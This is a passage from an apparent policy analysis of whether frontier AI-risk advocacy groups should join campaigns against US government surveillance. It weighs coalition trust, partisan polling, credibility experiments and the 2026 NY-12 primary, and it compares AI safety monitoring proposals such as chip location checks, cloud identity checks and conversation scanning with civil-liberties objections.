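Leicht himself describes part of this as a bet that a better deal would come later, and so far the bet has gone fairly well. In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would block new state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected that the bill left developers to decide whether to release a risky model, but it thanked the sponsors and said it looked forward to their further work. The tone was very different from that of the advertisements, which suggests that a group in a broad alliance can change its tone quickly when the offer changes.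 On 19 November, Trahan went further and called for a federal floor, under which more protective state laws would survive.

The groups don't deserve all the credit for the better terms. Trahan made that proposal after Democrats had won the House, which would have improved the terms anyway. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition to the June draft from industry, which had nothing to do with the coalition. Waiting also has a drawback, because none of the draft's safety rules are in force.

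The narrower bill may also show how much the alliance is worth. As Broadband Breakfast describes it, the FRONTIER Act protects state laws on children, state purchasing and the businesses that use AI, which many of the allies care about. The three areas it would take from the states are the ones frontier-risk groups worked on. If Congress returned to that version, child-safety groups and unions could get most of what they wanted and leave the alliance. Any goodwill from work on surveillance would be useful then, because the risk groups would be asking for help with something their allies no longer needed.

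A surveillance coalition could put a risk group in the position Leicht describes. Suppose negotiators offered to close the data broker loophole in exchange for renewing Section 702 without a warrant requirement. A group that worries mainly about AI and bulk data might want to accept, while EPIC and the ACLU might see the deal as giving up the most important reform. A group that had signed only the March letter, which asked just for the loophole to be closed, could welcome the offer without going back on its word. The Alliance for Secure AI and ARI would find that harder because they have endorsed both demands.

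Leicht's remedy is for donors to support more organizations with different allies, so that no single alliance decides what the whole field can accept. For a funder, this means it may be fine for one frontier-risk group to join the coalition against surveillance but unwise for all of them to do so.

### Trust from critics of the field

Some people who work on present harms from AI distrust the catastrophic-risk field. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a Brookings Institution criticism that AI safety debates favor abstract future scenarios over harms to marginalized communities. A former Biden official told Politico that the left in Washington regards effective altruists, who fund and staff much of the field, as "the devil". Others are suspicious because people worried about AI risk founded some of the leading AI companies.

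Work on surveillance could answer the complaint about abstract scenarios. A group that helps someone like Robert Williams, or tries to keep ICE from buying location data, is addressing a harm that exists now. This work would not reduce suspicion about the field's ties to AI companies, and could increase it. Frontier-risk groups became active on Section 702 just after the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so a critic could conclude that they were defending a company they like.

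Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with other constituencies. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. Surveys give him some support, since mass surveillance ranks fairly high among the public's worries about AI, while existential risk came last in every demographic group in a 2025 poll by Seismic. Leicht replies that the field's best asset is its expert credibility, which a popular movement could damage. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, adds in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that the two sides often can't agree on basic facts, such as how much water data centers use. This objection is weaker for surveillance than for most issues, because civil liberties groups tend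 to know the technology and the law well.

Organizations can sign the same letter without trusting each other. The Distributed AI Research Institute, whose founder Timnit Gebru is one of the field's best-known critics, signed the June 2025 letter along with Encode and ARI, and there is no reason to think this changed its view of them. Revanur suggests a better sign of trust. She says that when allies who trust Encode dislike a line in a bill, they call to ask about it before they object, and often change their minds. A group could track whether critics bring it their complaints privately, invite it to help draft letters rather than only sign them, or defend it when others attack it.

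By that standard, one signature probably earns very little trust. It takes four hours, and a critic who has spent ten years on police surveillance has good reason to discount it. Staying with a campaign after news coverage fades would be more likely to earn trust, but it is also the more demanding option, which did badly in the worked example.

### Consistency about power

If a group warns of AI-enabled dictatorship but stays silent while agencies buy Americans' location records, listeners may decide that it doesn't believe its own warnings, or that it objects to concentrated power only when people it dislikes hold it. Speaking up would remove that doubt, and a short public statement might do so as well as a long campaign.

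A campaigning organization would have to apply the same standard to everyone, however. EPIC has highlighted a report that Anthropic was willing to let its models analyze Section 702 data. A group that criticized the Pentagon in February but said nothing about this would look partial to Anthropic. A group that objected to government purchases of data under a Republican president but stopped objecting under a Democrat would look partisan.

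Looking for allies can make a group less consistent. Leicht complains that ARI's advertisements against Trahan didn't discuss the draft's safety rules, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Carson said in MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* that the aim was to mobilize a broad coalition, and children's safety is a real reason to defend state laws. But a congressional aide who knew ARI for its work on catastrophic risk might wonder which of its arguments it would still make if they didn't poll well. A group campaigning against surveillance can avoid this doubt by giving the reason that motivates it, such as the danger of a would-be dictator using cheap AI analysis, even when false arrests would make a better advertisement.

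Nobody seems to have measured whether this kind of consistency persuades anyone. A group could ask a few undecided congressional aides whether its silence or its statements on surveillance affected how they received its other warnings. If none had noticed the silence or the statements, the gain is too small to justify much work. A group that worries only about losing control of AI isn't inconsistent if it says nothing about data brokers, since it has never claimed that governments are the danger.

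## Estimating the partisan cost, issue by issue

A federal AI safety law will probably need votes from both parties, so a frontier-risk group has to worry about annoying either of them. The support it stands to lose from one party is its partisan exposure. A group can become exposed through its position, for example if it asks for limits on ICE and a Republican senator disagrees. It can also become exposed through its allies, since the same senator might agree that agencies shouldn't buy location data without a warrant but dislike seeing the group's name next to MoveOn's on a letter.

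The exposure from a position depends heavily on which kind of surveillance it concerns.

### Public opinion by party

In two polls about warrants, the gap between Democrats and Republicans varied widely by subject, from 3 points on AI monitoring to 74 points on ICE detentions. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, commissioned a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 adults in February 2026, during the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It found that 74 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans agreed that using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment. Change Research's *Public Divides Over ICE Mirror Washington Standoff as DHS Shuts Down* reports that 93 percent of Democrats and 19 percent of Republicans said ICE agents should need a warrant signed by a federal judge before they detain someone.

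Other polls on immigration enforcement show similar gaps. In PRRI's *Immigration Enforcement, ICE, and Civil Liberties in the Second Trump Administration*, 76 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats favored more money for ICE. In YouGov's *Most Americans want fewer immigration agents in Minneapolis* (2026), 18 percent of Republicans and 78 percent of Democrats wanted to abolish ICE. In August, AP-NORC's *Trump’s approval on immigration remains steady* (2026) found that 81 percent of Republicans and 7 percent of Democrats approved of the president's handling of immigration.

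None of these questions is about data. Some Republicans who support deportations may dislike agencies pooling their files, so a poll on sharing tax or health records with ICE might show a smaller partisan gap. But a lawmaker who hears that a group wants to limit ICE's access to records will probably think more about ICE than about the records.

Republicans also seem to support warrants more than they support companies that refuse the military. ITIF found that 65 percent of Republicans thought technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on how people use their products, but only 43 percent thought companies should be allowed to restrict their AI from uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Among Democrats the figures were 73 and 58 percent. Fifty-seven percent of Democrats opposed using emergency laws to make an AI company comply, but only 29 percent of Republicans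 did. So a group probably risks losing less Republican support by saying Congress should require a warrant than by saying Anthropic was right, even if it believes both.

Few people in either party want Section 702 renewed as it is. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a Data for Progress poll of 1,251 likely voters, in which 17 percent of Republicans and 9 percent of Democrats chose renewal without reforms. Among Democrats, 46 percent didn't want Congress to renew the law at all, while the most popular choice among Republicans, at 41 percent, was renewal with restrictions on buying personal data. The March letter asked for almost exactly what those Republicans wanted. A group that called for ending Section 702 would be closer to the Democrats.

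Advocates paid for some of these polls, and the wording reflects that. Demand Progress asked whether the government should be able to force AI companies to give it "unrestricted access" for analyzing citizens' personal data. Few people favor unrestricted access of any kind, so it isn't surprising that 66 percent of voters, including 52 percent of Republicans, said no. ARI commissioned a Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults on the same three days in March. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 76 percent were concerned that AI could enable "unprecedented government surveillance", but doesn't break the figure down by party.

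Wording affects the results even within a single survey. In ITIF's survey, 70 percent of respondents thought warrantless AI monitoring was unconstitutional, but only 46 percent said the government should use AI surveillance solely on specific targets with a court's warrant. Presumably some of the others wanted no AI surveillance at all, and some wanted to allow broader surveillance. The gap between the parties is a better guide to partisan cost than the level of support, because Democrats and Republicans at least answered the same question.

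A group also needs to know how partisan its main work already is. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. When the center asked again in June and July, the figures were 80 and 58 percent (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). Majorities in both parties hold this view, but the gap of more than 20 points is much larger than the one on AI monitoring and warrants. The questions are too different for an exact comparison. Still, a group that already lobbies for AI regulation probably doesn't become much more partisan by calling for a warrant requirement.

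| Position | Sponsor, date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI monitoring without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment | ITIF, February 2026, 1,976 adults | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Very concerned about government using AI for mass surveillance of citizens | ITIF, same survey | 59% | 48% | 11 |
| Companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons | ITIF, same survey | 58% | 43% | 15 |
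| Renew Section 702 without reforms | Demand Progress, 6–8 March 2026, 1,251 likely voters | 9% | 17% | 8 |
| Concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance | ARI, as reported by Rocco, 6–8 March 2026, 2,200 adults | 76% of all adults | 76% of all adults | Not reported |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 adults | 77% | 53% | 24 |
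| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026, 1,320 adults | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| ICE agents should need a federal judge's warrant to detain someone | Change Research, during the Homeland Security shutdown, national | 93% | 19% | 74 |
| More funding for ICE to arrest, detain and deport | PRRI, March 2026, national | 8% | 76% | 68 |
| Abolish ICE | YouGov, 6–9 February 2026, national | 78% | 18% | 60 |
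| Approve of Trump's handling of immigration | AP-NORC, August 2026, national | 7% | 81% | 74 |

The table has no rows for police facial recognition or commercial spyware, and borrowing a number for them from another row would be a mistake. PRRI found that 67 percent of Americans view their local police favorably, twice the share for ICE. A campaign that looks hostile to the police therefore takes on a popular institution, although many people who like the police may also want limits on face searches. Most voters have probably never thought about spyware, so the partisan cost of campaigning against it would depend mainly on officials. A group serious about either campaign could pay for two or three questions in a national survey and ask for the results by party.

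### Lawmakers and officials

Most voters will never hear about a risk group's position. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The people who could punish the group for its position are lawmakers, their staff, agency officials and donors, and their views can differ greatly from the public's.

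The warrant campaign is unusually bipartisan in Congress. EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), the letter of 1 June, lists three reform bills. Lee sponsors one with Wyden and another with Dick Durbin, also a Democrat. Andy Biggs, a conservative Republican from Arizona, introduced the third. In 2020 the Senate voted 77–19 to give outside lawyers a larger role before the intelligence court. In 2025, as Demand Progress pointed out in its March letter, Montana unanimously approved a law to close the data broker loophole for its own state agencies.

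The opponents are bipartisan too. Republican leaders and the Democrats Himes and Warner have all tried to renew Section 702 without a warrant requirement. A group that joins this campaign will annoy people in both parties who sit on the intelligence committees and please people in both parties who distrust those committees, so the harm to the group isn't really partisan.

Anthropic's experience shows how differently officials and the public can react. The administration tried to cut the company off from federal business. But Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that in a 2026 Harris poll on corporate reputations, Anthropic's score differed by only 1 point between Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI's gap had grown from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points, with Republicans more favorable. Refusing the government evidently didn't ruin Anthropic's reputation among Republican voters, but their goodwill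 didn't protect the company from the Pentagon. A nonprofit has no defense contracts to lose, but this administration has also threatened some nonprofits' tax status.

### The company a group keeps

The March letter made a bipartisan demand, but its signers leaned left. The 133 groups included MoveOn, Progressive Democrats of America, Grassroots Democrats HQ, and No Tech for Apartheid, which campaigns against technology contracts with Israel. Indivisible, which formed to oppose Trump, signed along with three of its local chapters. The Libertas Institute was one of the few signers that a Republican office would recognize as friendly. In Demand Progress' *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress* (2026), the organizers described the coalition as "leading AI, civil rights, tech and progressive organizations".

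EPIC's June letter described its signers as a "broad, bipartisan civil society coalition", but the bills they supported were more bipartisan than the 78 organizations themselves. Compared with the March letter, it gained the Consumer Choice Center, a free-market group, and lost the two organizations with "Democrats" in their names. But six local Indivisible chapters signed, twice as many as in March, and so did the Southern Poverty Law Center, which many conservatives strongly dislike. An aide who wanted to dismiss the Alliance for Secure AI as a left-wing group could cite either list.

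ARI's letter of 18 June carried less of this risk because it had only about 15 signers, none of them an arm of the Democratic Party. But Rocco's list has no clearly conservative group either, and it includes the National Action Network, Al Sharpton's organization. The frontier-risk groups' most balanced letter was the one the Alliance for Secure AI wrote in February with Common Cause and Young Americans for Liberty. One libertarian group is much more noticeable among three signers than among 133.

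These partisan effects matter less for a group that already has the same associations. More than 200 organizations, many of them progressive, have signed letters against preemption. In April, 13 organizations, including AI safety groups, signed a letter urging five Democratic members of Congress to reject an endorsement from an AI industry super PAC. The letter's title, as given in Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), does not sound neutral, though the letter had nothing to do with surveillance. One more letter with progressive allies changes little for a group that signed the April letter, but a group that has stayed off such lists could seriously damage its good relations with Republican offices by signing its first.

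### Experiments on lost credibility

Experiments on scientists and scientific journals give some idea of how much credibility experts lose when they speak out. They suggest that the loss depends more on how partisan the speech is than on whether it falls outside the expert's field, although experts are usually warned about the latter.

Endorsing a candidate did the most damage. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden the previous year, and the others read about its new visual design. Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement reduced trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the bottom fifth. Trust in its impartiality fell by 0.63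 standard deviations.

The endorsement also changed behavior. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, the share of Trump supporters who asked for *Nature*'s dropped from 37 to 23 percent. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and the endorsement didn't noticeably change anyone's opinion of the candidates. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations, which was less than the fall in their trust in *Nature*. If something similar happens with risk groups, one group's partisan mistake could hurt others that had no part in it.

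Signs of party allegiance also reduce credibility. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), 1,700 Americans rated fictional academics whose political posts were based on real tweets. They rated strong Democrats 11 percent less credible than neutral scientists, moderate Democrats 7 percent less, moderate Republicans 9 percent less and strong Republicans 39 percent less. The main results held in a second sample of 2,000 people. Democratic respondents rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, so a left-leaning scientist who talked only to Democrats would not notice a penalty.

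Activism for a cause seems to hurt credibility less. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) asked 491 Americans to rate two climate scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who only explained research to the public. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They agreed about equally with the two scientists' messages. A second study found that scientists arrested at protests also seemed less competent and more hypocritical, and that people trusted their field less.

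Nonpartisan policy advocacy may not reduce an advocate's credibility. John Kotcher's research team showed more than 1,200 adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. The posts ranged from presenting new evidence to supporting particular policies. One of the researchers reports in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that calls for action on climate change and for lower emissions from coal plants didn't noticeably reduce the scientist's credibility. Only a call for more nuclear power stations did. The experiment didn't test partisan statements, and participants thought all the posts were more scientific than political.

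Alabrese and colleagues surveyed 128 scientists, who expected political comments to hurt them slightly outside their expertise and help them slightly within it. But these scientists also overestimated the penalty for political posts in general. In another of the experiments, economists who shared research on a politically charged topic lost credibility with Republicans when the findings leaned left, even if they gave no sign of supporting a party, so their expertise didn't protect them much. An AI group that publishes a careful study of how ICE uses AI might likewise lose Republican readers, even if it stays within its field.

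These results apply only in part to advocacy groups. A letter about data brokers is much more like Kotcher's policy posts than like an endorsement of Biden, so Zhang's large numbers are probably an upper limit for the warrant campaign. A demand to abolish ICE would be closer to signaling support for a party. People also expect advocacy groups to take political positions. In Zhang's experiment, the loss among Trump supporters was two to three times as large for those who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as for those who had been sure of it. A research institute that suddenly joins a campaign could therefore lose more than ARI would. In a survey described in *Public Views on Charity Politicization* (2025), six in ten Americans said charities were more involved in politics than ten years earlier, so fewer people may be surprised now.

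The experiments also measured the reactions of ordinary people, most of whom had just met the scientist. A committee aide may have known the group's staff for years and will judge them on much more than one letter. The aide could react more mildly or more strongly than the public, because a good relationship can survive a disagreement, but aides also notice and remember things that the public doesn't.

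There is some evidence on how nonprofits affect support for a policy, but it doesn't cover what they lose by getting involved. Bell, Fryar and Johnson (2021), in *Exploring Public Perceptions of Nonprofit Policy Advocacy*, found that a nonprofit's involvement made people think better of a proposal when it was uncontroversial. This benefit might disappear once people heard that the policy's effectiveness was disputed. If that applies here, a risk group's endorsement helps least on immigration, where it is also likely to harm the group most.

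### The primary in New York's 12th district

In 2026 an AI industry super PAC, Leading the Future, attacked Alex Bores, a supporter of AI regulation, over immigration surveillance. Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was running for Congress in a heavily Democratic part of Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires major AI developers to disclose their safety protocols. Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores (2026) writes that the super PAC named him its top target in November 2025 because he had already beaten the industry once.

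The attack was about Bores's old job at Palantir, where he worked from November 2014 to March 2019. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* reports that an affiliate of Leading the Future spent $326,000 on an advertisement that accused him of making hundreds of thousands of dollars from "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". Bores's lawyers demanded that the group and the television stations stop running it. He said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had refused to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract he did work on.

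Bores's record was still a little awkward. He has said he quit because Palantir was going to renew its ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. But City & State's *Alex Bores’ work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* notes that people had been publicly raising concerns about the contract for two years before he left. The super PAC's record was awkward too, since Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was reportedly one of its backers. A spokesman replied that Lonsdale's money had gone to an affiliate that supports Republicans.

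Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won 39 percent of the vote. There is little evidence that the ICE advertisement caused his defeat. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favorite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Groups in favor of AI safety rules, including one that Anthropic funds, spent $19 million for Bores, against $8 million from Leading the Future. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash had carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin sides with Bores, but nobody has published anything that separates the effect of the advertisement from everything else. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so his win did not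 give the industry an opponent of regulation.

The Bores race shows that opponents of AI regulation will pick whatever subject hurts most with a given audience, whether or not they care about it. In Manhattan, the damaging accusation was that Bores had helped ICE. In a Republican primary, the same strategists might well attack a candidate for wanting to abolish it. They could use a risk group's campaign against ICE in that primary, and its staff's or donors' ties to Palantir in a race like Bores's. But no risk group's position on surveillance was at issue in the Bores race, so we can't use it to estimate how much such a position would hurt a group.

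On the same day, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate after openly defying White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill. The bill wasn't about surveillance either, but his win suggests that Republicans can disagree with Trump about AI and survive politically.

### Adding the cost to the worked example

In the earlier example, signing a surveillance letter took four hours that would have added 0.004 percentage points to the core bill's chance of passing. Suppose that one Republican committee member's help adds one percentage point to that chance, and that signing a letter about data brokers has a 1 percent chance of losing that help. The expected loss is 0.01 points, two and a half times the value of the four hours. To be worthwhile, the signature would then have to bring the core bill between two and seven extra supporters, instead of one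 or two.

If a letter against ICE had a 10 percent chance of losing the same committee member's support, the group would need between 14 and 52 extra supporters to offset that risk. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why a small chance of losing an important Republican matters more than the staff time. They also leave out possible gains. A letter about warrants might make Senator Lee's office more willing to talk about AI safety. If that were as likely as losing the committee member, and helped as much as the loss would hurt, the two would cancel out. It is hard to think of a Republican office that a letter against ICE would win over.

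### Silence and the change of control in Congress

People who favor campaigning reply that silence is partisan too, because Democrats may decide that a quiet group is protecting its access to a Republican White House. This could matter more as AI becomes a partisan issue. In the Harris poll that Axios covered, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

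The reply is reasonable, but Zhang's results suggest that speaking is riskier than silence. The journal's endorsement raised trust in its knowledge by only 0.11 standard deviations among Biden supporters, a gain it would have missed by staying silent, and lowered that trust by 0.85 among Trump supporters. Silence might do more harm to a group whose whole subject is concentrated power, since people have more reason to expect it to speak, but it would do almost none to a biosecurity group. A group can also speak about purchased data, where the parties mostly agree, without saying anything about deportation.

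The November elections are a stronger reason to revise the estimate. From January, Democrats will decide which bills get hearings in both houses, so a Republican who is annoyed about a surveillance letter will have less power to block a safety bill in committee. But most bills will still need some Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. He also still controls the federal agencies. A group that treats Republicans as irrelevant for two years may need their support again after 2028.

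On Section 702, the change could even make speaking out more politically damaging. Himes and Warner are the obvious candidates to lead the two intelligence committees in January. A group that asks for a warrant requirement next year may have to persuade Democratic chairs, and may annoy them.

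## Checking for conflict with safety proposals that require monitoring

This December, a frontier-risk group could ask Congress both to stop agencies from buying Americans' location records without a court order and to have the government track where exported AI chips end up. Congress might decide both questions in the annual defense bill, which might renew Section 702 and include the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed bills restricting chip sales to China, which lawmakers on his committee want in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

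The Chip Security Act is a monitoring proposal, a safety policy that relies on watching equipment, companies or people. An opponent of the bill could quote a group's own warnings about mass surveillance at a hearing. How much this hurts depends on what information the proposal would collect, and about whom.

### Six monitoring proposals

Many AI developers rent computers from cloud companies, so one way to find out who is training a dangerous model is to make those companies check who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed this in early 2024. According to the law firm Fenwick's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, providers would verify the identity of foreign users and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could also forbid providers to serve certain customers. *Know-Your-Customer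 Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that the rule was aimed at non-Americans using American cloud computers to train powerful AI. But a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking, so Americans would presumably have to identify themselves too.

A newer rule requires much less information about individuals. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued it in November to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data center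 has to know who owns its big corporate customers but needs to know little about a student who rents one chip.

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Exporters would have to report any chip found in the wrong place or with the wrong user, and the Commerce Department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to comply with the act: inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Representative Bill Huizenga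 offered for the defense bill, would have the Commerce Department first assess the possible methods.

Engineers call the signal method a ping. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow the location to a region, but this doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 paper from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends pings backed by physical inspections, but warns that the method has serious shortcomings and would mainly give investigators leads. The semiconductor industry's trade association has called the mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the act, told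 reporters that Nvidia's staff had privately assured him they could do it.

Rules on large training runs apply to AI developers. The European Union's AI Act makes companies notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much stricter rules in a treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would have to approve the run before it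 began.

AI companies also watch their users. They run automated classifiers on conversations to find, for example, people trying to make a biological weapon, and employees may review what the classifiers flag. OpenAI has said it may refer a user to the police if its reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. Scher and colleagues note that many companies already monitor users this way, but that it is unclear how comprehensively.

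Biosecurity groups support similar checks on DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the buyer is a legitimate laboratory. Many already do this voluntarily. The Nuclear Threat Initiative helped set up an international body to promote screening, and many biosecurity experts want laws requiring every supplier to screen orders.

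The last proposal, verification of MIRI's halt, would combine several kinds of monitoring. Governments would find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, move it into a declared facility or declare the facility it was in, and update a register of chips every 90 days. Inspectors could install cameras and measure the power the chips used. Because better algorithms could make up for fewer chips, the treaty would also restrict research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields, and those researchers' employment would be tracked. Either country could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, and if both agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in.

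The table compares the six. The last column is a judgment about how easily a government could use the same system against people who have nothing to do with dangerous technology.

| Proposal | Who is watched | Data taken | Who sees it | Legal process | Use against ordinary people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity checks (2024 proposal) | Cloud customers, mainly foreign ones | Identities, and reports of large training runs | Provider, and the Commerce Department for the reports | No court order for the reports | Fairly easy, because activists and journalists use cloud services too |
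| Chip location checks | Companies that hold exported chips | Each chip's location and user | Exporter or a third party, and the Commerce Department | Export control rules | Hard |
| Training run reports | AI developers | Size of the run; under MIRI's draft, also code and data | Regulator; under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese inspectors | Regulation or treaty | Hard, except through personal information in training data |
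| Scanning of conversations | Every user | Everything the user types | Classifier, some employees, sometimes police | Company's terms; usually a court order if police demand records | Very easy |
| DNA order screening | Laboratories and other buyers | Sequence and buyer's identity | Supplier or screening service | None for the supplier's own check | Hard, because few people order DNA |
| Verification of a halt | Chip owners, AI developers and AI researchers | Chip registers, code, interviews, job changes, intelligence | Treaty body, American and Chinese governments | Treaty and each country's own law | Possible, through the intelligence gathering |

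A proposal generally conflicts less with a campaign against surveillance the more it focuses on monitoring chips and buildings. Privacy advocates would worry most about scanning conversations, though Congress pays less attention to that than to chips.

### Objections from civil liberties groups

The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, opposed the 2024 cloud proposal. Its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that the rule would produce "large collections of personal data that are inconsistent with privacy rights". Governments would order providers to hand over the data and hackers would try to steal it, so a rule meant to improve security could make customers less safe.

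It also objected that the Commerce Department hadn't explained how the proposal fit with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The act generally prohibits providers from giving the government information about their customers without legal process, but under the proposal they would report certain foreign customers to the department.

This is very close to the complaint about data brokers, since in both cases the government gets information from a company without having to persuade a judge. A frontier-risk group that wanted to close the data broker loophole while supporting the 2024 proposal as written would have to explain why foreign cloud customers deserve less protection. It could say that training a large model, unlike carrying a phone, is rare and potentially dangerous. That seems reasonable for the reports on large training runs, but it doesn't justify collecting the identity of everyone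 who rents a server.

Some of the alliance's members sell cloud computing and would have to pay for the checks, so they may have concerns besides privacy. The Consumer Choice Center objected in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the rule covered every provider and threatened free speech. This free-market group also signed EPIC's June 2026 letter on Section 702, as did the Alliance for Secure AI. If a risk group joins the surveillance coalition and then supports identity checks, some of its new allies may testify for the other side.

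Nvidia has used the language of civil liberties against chip controls, asking for "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, its Action Fund, supports the Chip Security Act and replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids all of these. But the clause it quotes states only that the bill should not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch, which is not the same as banning them.

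Cotton's original bill gave privacy advocates more to worry about. It required the Commerce Department to study ways to check what chips are computing and to change how smuggled chips work. The department could add further mechanisms to achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that it considered appropriate. The only privacy protection was an instruction to "prioritize confidentiality" when implementing these further mechanisms. A risk group that wants strict limits on the FBI's searches should probably want tighter wording in its own bill.

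### The vulnerable world hypothesis

None of these proposals involves watching the whole population. But there is a well-known argument that preventing catastrophe may eventually require it, and an opponent could use that argument to claim that risk groups are bound to favor mass surveillance in the end.

In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. His example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon out of common household materials. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, we will at some point reach capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless we leave our present condition. In that condition, governments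 can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve problems together, and at least a few people would cause enormous destruction if they could.

If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. The threat of prison won't deter someone who expects to die, and we can't undo the destruction. We would have to keep the technology from being developed, change what people want, or stop every attempt before it succeeded. To illustrate the last option, Bostrom describes a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. AI would analyze the recordings as they came in and alert a human officer to anything suspicious.

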